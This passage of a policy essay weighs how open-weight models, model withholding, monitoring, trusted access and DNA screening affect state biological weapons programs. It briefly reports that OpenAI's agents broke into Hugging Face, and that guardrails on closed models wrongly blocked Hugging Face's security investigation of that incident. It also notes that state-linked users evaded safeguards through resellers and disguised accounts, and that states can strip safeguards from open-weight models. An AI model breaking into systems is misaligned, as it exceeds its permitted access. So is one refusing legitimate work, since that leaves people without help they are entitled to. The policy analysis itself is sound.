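Toner argues that a government can restrict whichever models are best at the moment, because building them takes enormous resources. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen, soon becomes cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. Permanent restrictions would become more invasive and less effective over time. She supports temporary delays if governments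 use the time.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers train models with a given ability, while the performance effect lets the biggest spenders train better models. Large developers therefore tend to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones, before others reach them. Pilz and colleagues call this interval a critical period for strengthening society's defences.

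Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who can run the model can use it without waiting until they can afford to train an equivalent. If the cost of training to a given level fell tenfold every year, a state with a hundredth of the leader's budget would have to wait two years before it could afford to train its own equivalent of the leader's model. If another developer published an equivalent after six months, the state would have to wait only that long.

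A long-lasting lead in AI does not guarantee protection against people using weaker models. Pilz and colleagues expect better models to help defenders in cybersecurity, but warn that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks if models approach a point where further improvement has little practical use.

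### What defenders can finish in four to eight months

Software defenders can do a lot in a few months. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for disclosing a software flaw, which gives the vendor 90 days to fix it, sometimes with 30 more. Even a four-month lag is about long enough for such a fix. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

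Landolt and colleagues model the race between attackers and defenders as a game and find that defenders gain from having a better model than attackers. Giving both sides a new model at once can leave defenders no better off, or even worse off, because an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and wait for users to install it. The defenders' gain depends on releasing the model to them early, while attackers can't get it. Even in software, the last users may install the fix long after the lag has ended.

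Biological defence is usually slower. In four to eight months, a government could probably train hospital staff, distribute stockpiled protective equipment, rehearse its response to an outbreak and use a frontier model to look for weaknesses in its plans. Researchers could design and screen some candidate treatments on computers. But eight months is hardly enough time to finish clinical trials, build factories or set up a national network for detecting new diseases. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and those vaccines had exceptional funding and drew on years of earlier research.

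The limit on the overall speed-up applies to defenders too. If a new treatment takes 60 months to develop and AI can speed up 12 of them, a model that doubles the speed of that part saves six months. Development still takes 54 months, far longer than the lag.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before an adversary gets a substitute. If the defence takes D months on average and the substitute takes S, and no public release comes first, the chance is

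S / (S + D)

When the defence and the adversary both average six months, defenders win half the time. If the defence averages 24 months instead, they win a fifth of the time. That is probably too optimistic for a vaccine, because the formula assumes that a project is as likely to finish in its first month as in any later one. Commey calculates that defenders have about an 11% chance of winning if the defence averages 24 months, the adversary averages three months, and public release comes after 12 months.

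Unlike the bad actors Toner mainly has in mind, a state program still has work to do after it gets the model. If that work takes three years, defenders have those three years as well as the lag to prepare. But they may not know that the program exists or what it is making, so they need defences that work against many threats. Toner's suggestions include broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, though she says she is no expert on biosecurity. She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, but this is likely to do more against small groups that rely on commercial suppliers than against states.

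A mature program that already has weapons leaves other governments no time to prepare. If the American allegations about Russia are right, general defences against biological attack were overdue before any of these models existed. An AI model might make the threat worse, but a government can't use the lag to work out when its defences must be ready.

Governments can lengthen the buffer by starting earlier, without restricting anyone. If a developer takes two months to recognise a dangerous ability and warn them, a six-month buffer shrinks to four. A forecast six months before the ability appears would instead double the original six months to twelve. Toner thought in 2025 that models were already so close to helping novices create known pathogens that work on defences should begin. If open-weight models trailed the frontier in this field by their usual lag, the buffer she described had run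 out by early 2026.

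## What can withholding frontier models achieve when open ones exist?

A government or company can delay a weapons program by withholding a frontier model from it, and the program may also waste money and effort trying to get round the restrictions. Because a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may also find out about the program if the program's scientists try to use the model.

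### Capability, friction and information

Withholding a frontier model sets a weapons program back only slightly if the program can soon download an equivalent open model. If open models lag the frontier by six months, withholding delays the program by at most six months, and by only 1.5 months in the earlier hypothetical example.

Blocked accounts and refused requests can delay a weapons program no longer than switching to an open-weight model would, unless its managers misjudge how good the open-weight models are. The state-linked scientists in Anthropic's September report depended on resellers and disguised accounts, which cost money and can fail in the middle of a project. A program will put up with these problems only while the frontier model is worth the trouble. If switching to an open-weight model would delay it by 1.5 months, it has no reason to lose more time than that trying to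 keep using the frontier model.

Closed models also let their developers learn about a weapons program, but only if the program uses them. According to CBS News, Anthropic could make its September disclosure partly because its models run on a system it oversees. If the same scientists had run Kimi K3 on their own servers, Anthropic would have had nothing to report. The company shared its findings with government authorities and, where appropriate, with other AI companies, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company didn't name the institutions publicly because exposure could harm legitimate research. Governments may therefore have learned much more from these cases than the public did.

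### Ban a suspect or keep watching?

A ban takes the frontier model away from a suspect, but the provider then stops seeing the suspect's work. Suppose that a ban would delay a program by d months. If the provider instead keeps serving the program and watching it, there is a probability p that this exposes the program and sets it back by D months, for example because inspectors arrive or suppliers withdraw. Watching delays the program more on average if

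p × D > d

If exposure would set the program back three years and a ban would delay it by 1.5 months, watching is better than a ban when the chance of exposure is above about 4%. If a ban would delay it by six months, the chance has to be above 17%. The closer open-weight models are to the frontier, the less a ban achieves and the stronger the case for watching.

Watching may have less than a 4% chance of exposing a program. Anthropic did not establish that any of its five biological cases involved a weapons program, although it saw thousands of messages in one of them. A state that expects an American company to read its requests will keep the most revealing work on its own machines. The calculation also assumes that a frontier model only saves time. If the model solved a problem that the program's scientists could not otherwise solve, the provider would have made a terrible mistake by continuing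 to serve them.

A provider can also restrict a suspect to its weaker models. According to Leong, Anthropic did this with suspicious accounts. If the weaker model is no better than the best open-weight model, the suspect gains little beyond what they could download, and the company can still see their requests. This may be the best compromise for suspects whose purpose is unclear.

Leaving the account open is uncomfortable, though, because the company would knowingly be helping with research that it suspects of serving a weapons program, and it would have to defend that choice if the suspicion proved right. A government should make this decision, because it can compare what the company sees with its other intelligence and act on the result. A company acting alone has good reason to ban the account. Even then, it may soon be able to observe the user again, since the operator of the platform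 for life scientists returned within days of its ban.

### Trusted access and its cost to science

Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, according to passages of its September report quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. Its safeguards then were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance", so newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 refuse a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

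Trusted access is the exception to these refusals. The developer checks who a user is and what the work is for, then gives approved users the abilities it withholds from everyone else. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes.

The withheld abilities are valuable in medicine. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the company does not make protein design and other research biology generally available in its most capable model. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information someone would use to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine or an antidote. Any rule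 broad enough to cover most weapons work will therefore also cover medical research.

Vetting helps, but it makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply for access and 100 of them work for weapons programs. If the vetting rejects 80 of the 100 and 5% of the others, it turns away 495 legitimate scientists, about six for every weapons scientist it rejects. Those 495 people may lose weeks on an appeal or give up on the model.

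Refusals can also hamper people responding to an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Guardrails could similarly block a public health laboratory studying an unfamiliar outbreak.

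Steph Guerra defends managed access in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), provided that its operators define precisely who is a legitimate user and give those people the most powerful tools. She points to human genome data, which researchers can use under controlled conditions that protect privacy. Britain is trying a version of this with its new AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind aims to provide trusted access to its frontier models.

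Vetting works less well against states than against private actors, because a state's weapons scientists may have the institute, publications and ethics committee that a lone extremist lacks. The grant application for the military institute, for example, described its researchers as civilians. To exclude such people, a developer has to check who controls an institution as well as whether it is real, and may end up excluding every scientist in some countries, most of whom would be doing ordinary research.

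Open-weight models reduce both the benefit and the harm of trusted access. If they are nearly as good as the closed model, a scientist whom Anthropic turns away loses little by using one, but so does a weapons program. If the closed model is far ahead, turning people away hinders weapons programs more but also does more harm to medicine. Trusted access is therefore most justified for abilities that are new, dangerous and not yet in any open-weight model. Developers should relax the restrictions as open-weight models catch up, unless monitoring those users is valuable in itself.

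### How often models refuse

SecureBio has compared how well closed and open-weight models refuse dangerous requests. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark of 542 prompts that 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts no matter who asks. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should answer these only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are close to dangerous subjects.

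SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, while the least cautious refused fewer than a tenth. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and all answered at least 75%. The harmless prompts that models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects.

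This suggests that a model can be much more careful without becoming useless to ordinary biologists. But BioTIER counts it as a success when a model refuses any of the 149 dual-use prompts from a user it hasn't verified, even if that user is a legitimate vaccine researcher. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the main drawback of strict refusals. It also doesn't yet grade the quality of the answers or test how hard the safeguards are to get round.

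Closed developers can change their safeguards after release. In the three months before SecureBio finished its paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the dangerous and dual-use prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter outside the model, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a version with stronger safeguards, but it can't replace the copies people already have.

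SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. That is true of any ability open-weight models already have. But safeguards still restrict access to the newest abilities until open-weight models catch up, and they offer some security against novices who would use a familiar chatbot but never set up their own model.

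The difference in refusals hardly matters for a state, because its engineers could cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A model that refused every dangerous prompt in the benchmark would give little more protection than one that refused none. As open-weight models become more capable, a closed model's safeguards become less valuable against a state, however many dangerous prompts the open-weight models refuse when they are released.

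### The dispute over publishing weights

If open-weight models weaken the protection on closed ones, governments could try to stop developers from publishing weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered acting against open-weight models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories. More than 70 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter against restrictions, and the list later grew to over 200.

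Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories think prohibition is the wrong response. They say that open-weight models let organisations control their own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that more people can find flaws in a model they can examine, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

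Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology a capable model might help someone create a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

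Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested, since neither wants a ban and both accept that the risks are real. They mainly disagree about what should happen before there is proof of harm, and on this point Amodei has the better argument. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a product its maker can withdraw, but nobody can withdraw published weights. By the time someone demonstrates a serious harm, the model that caused it will be on thousands of machines. The letter's examples of defence also come from cybersecurity, where a fix can take days, and it doesn't discuss biology.

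But the test he proposes would protect people only if models that fail it stay unpublished, and he doesn't say who would enforce that. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. Even a global rule on publication would not stop a government from using a model that a company in its own country had built and kept private. The rule would do more against states without a strong AI industry, because they depend on models that others publish.

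Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a higher threshold for opposing publication. He thinks people worried mainly about humanity losing control of AI should not campaign against publishing even models that could help amateurs make bioweapons, because outside researchers can study open-weight models to make AI safer. He would probably change his mind once a model could greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy itself without human help, or significantly accelerate bioweapons research.

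The last of these conditions is the one that matters for states. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 can likely accelerate expert teams, which suggests that frontier models are close to meeting this condition, although the company says they have not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Open-weight models would then be only months from meeting it. One critic also questions the benefit that Greenblatt's argument depends on, because safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and preferred much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could keep publishing small models and delay the largest without losing much safety research.

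### Testing and protecting open-weight models

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test more than the version it publishes, because users can modify the model. Paskov and colleagues propose four criteria for such tests, and only one model family in their review met all four. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a rare example of a developer modifying its own model before release to see how dangerous it could become. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers release models in tiers, with more openness for those that careful assessment shows to be safe. This would be more precise than a single rule for all open-weight models, but it depends on tests that few developers run.

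Testing can only help a developer decide whether to publish a model. To make a published model less dangerous, the developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data or try to remove what the model has learned from it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends information removal, among other measures. This should work best against novices, who don't already have the missing knowledge.

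Filtering is much less promising against a state. A state's scientists already have most of the knowledge that filtering removes, and they would value the model mainly for its reasoning, which filtering leaves in place. Anthropic's finding about distillation supports this, since training on exchanges with little biology in them could still improve a model's dangerous biological abilities. Filtering too much also makes a model worse for legitimate biologists.

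Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. Guerra says it's unclear whether they will ever succeed, and that closed models can also be tampered with. Amodei mentions promising work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to keep different abilities in separate parts of a model. None of these methods can change models that are already public, so a state could keep using an older public model until the protected ones became clearly better.

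### Controls that work whichever model a program uses

A government can avoid these difficulties by controlling things other than the model. RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Three restrict information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and the people who order them. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three are early warning, attribution (identifying who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks.

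RAND distinguishes between lone individuals, who may be stopped by a lack of materials or information, and state programs, which can work around such barriers. According to the key findings in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, states "might be immune to access controls", so governments have to persuade them that an attack's drawbacks would be too great or its benefits too small. The table applies this distinction to the main measures.

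| Measure | Does it work if the program uses an open-weight model offline? | Private actors | A state with its own laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and vetting on closed models | No | Stops many for as long as the lag lasts | Short delay |
| Monitoring of closed models | No | Can expose a plot | Can expose careless staff |
| Safeguards in open-weight models | Partly | Hinders the unskilled | Almost no effect |
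| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Yes | Strong barrier | Weak, unless the program relies on foreign suppliers |
| Intelligence and inspections | Yes | Useful | The main way to find a program |
| Attribution | Yes | Weak against people who expect to be caught | Strong if punishment is likely |
| Vaccines, protective equipment and outbreak response | Yes | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm and the reason to attack |

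Screening is the best of these measures against private actors. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order and who placed it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most effective place to intervene, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also treats synthetic DNA as a critical choke point, along with safeguards on models, but it is about terrorism. By November, the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

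A state with its own laboratories and authority over domestic suppliers can exempt its weapons program from screening rules. Screening still matters for a new program that has to buy abroad, where an unusual order might also alert another government.

RAND emphasizes combining weak signals. Someone who questions several AI models and orders from several suppliers may look harmless to each company but suspicious to anyone who sees the whole pattern. No single company can see that pattern, so RAND calls for a shared system. A mature state program that uses an offline model and domestic suppliers would leave few of these traces. Defectors, satellite images, inspections and intercepted communications are more likely to reveal it, and none of these depends on which model the program uses.

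Attribution works by changing what a state expects to gain. Let G be what the state would gain by using a biological weapon, q the chance that others prove it was responsible, and L what it would then lose. A state that thinks this through will not use the weapon if

q × L > G

If G is 10 and L is 30, the state holds back once q is above one third. If other governments would do little and L is only 12, even an 80% chance of being identified is not enough. Better forensic science raises q but not L. Investigators proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times, so identifying a state evidently doesn't always deter it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, says investigators are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls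 for more investment in AI for disease surveillance, medical treatments and forensics.

Vaccines, stockpiles and fast outbreak response reduce G, even when nobody has identified the attacker. But they work better against some weapons than others. Deanna Lee, the host of a RAND podcast (2026), described the strategy as focused on disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Many state programs have aimed to make poisons for assassination or weapons for the battlefield, and disease surveillance does little to prevent a single poisoning.

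RAND warns that some of the measures it proposes will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Countries already cooperate more on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The OPCW can send inspectors to check what governments declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so finding hidden biological programs depends mostly on national intelligence services, which have often been wrong about them.
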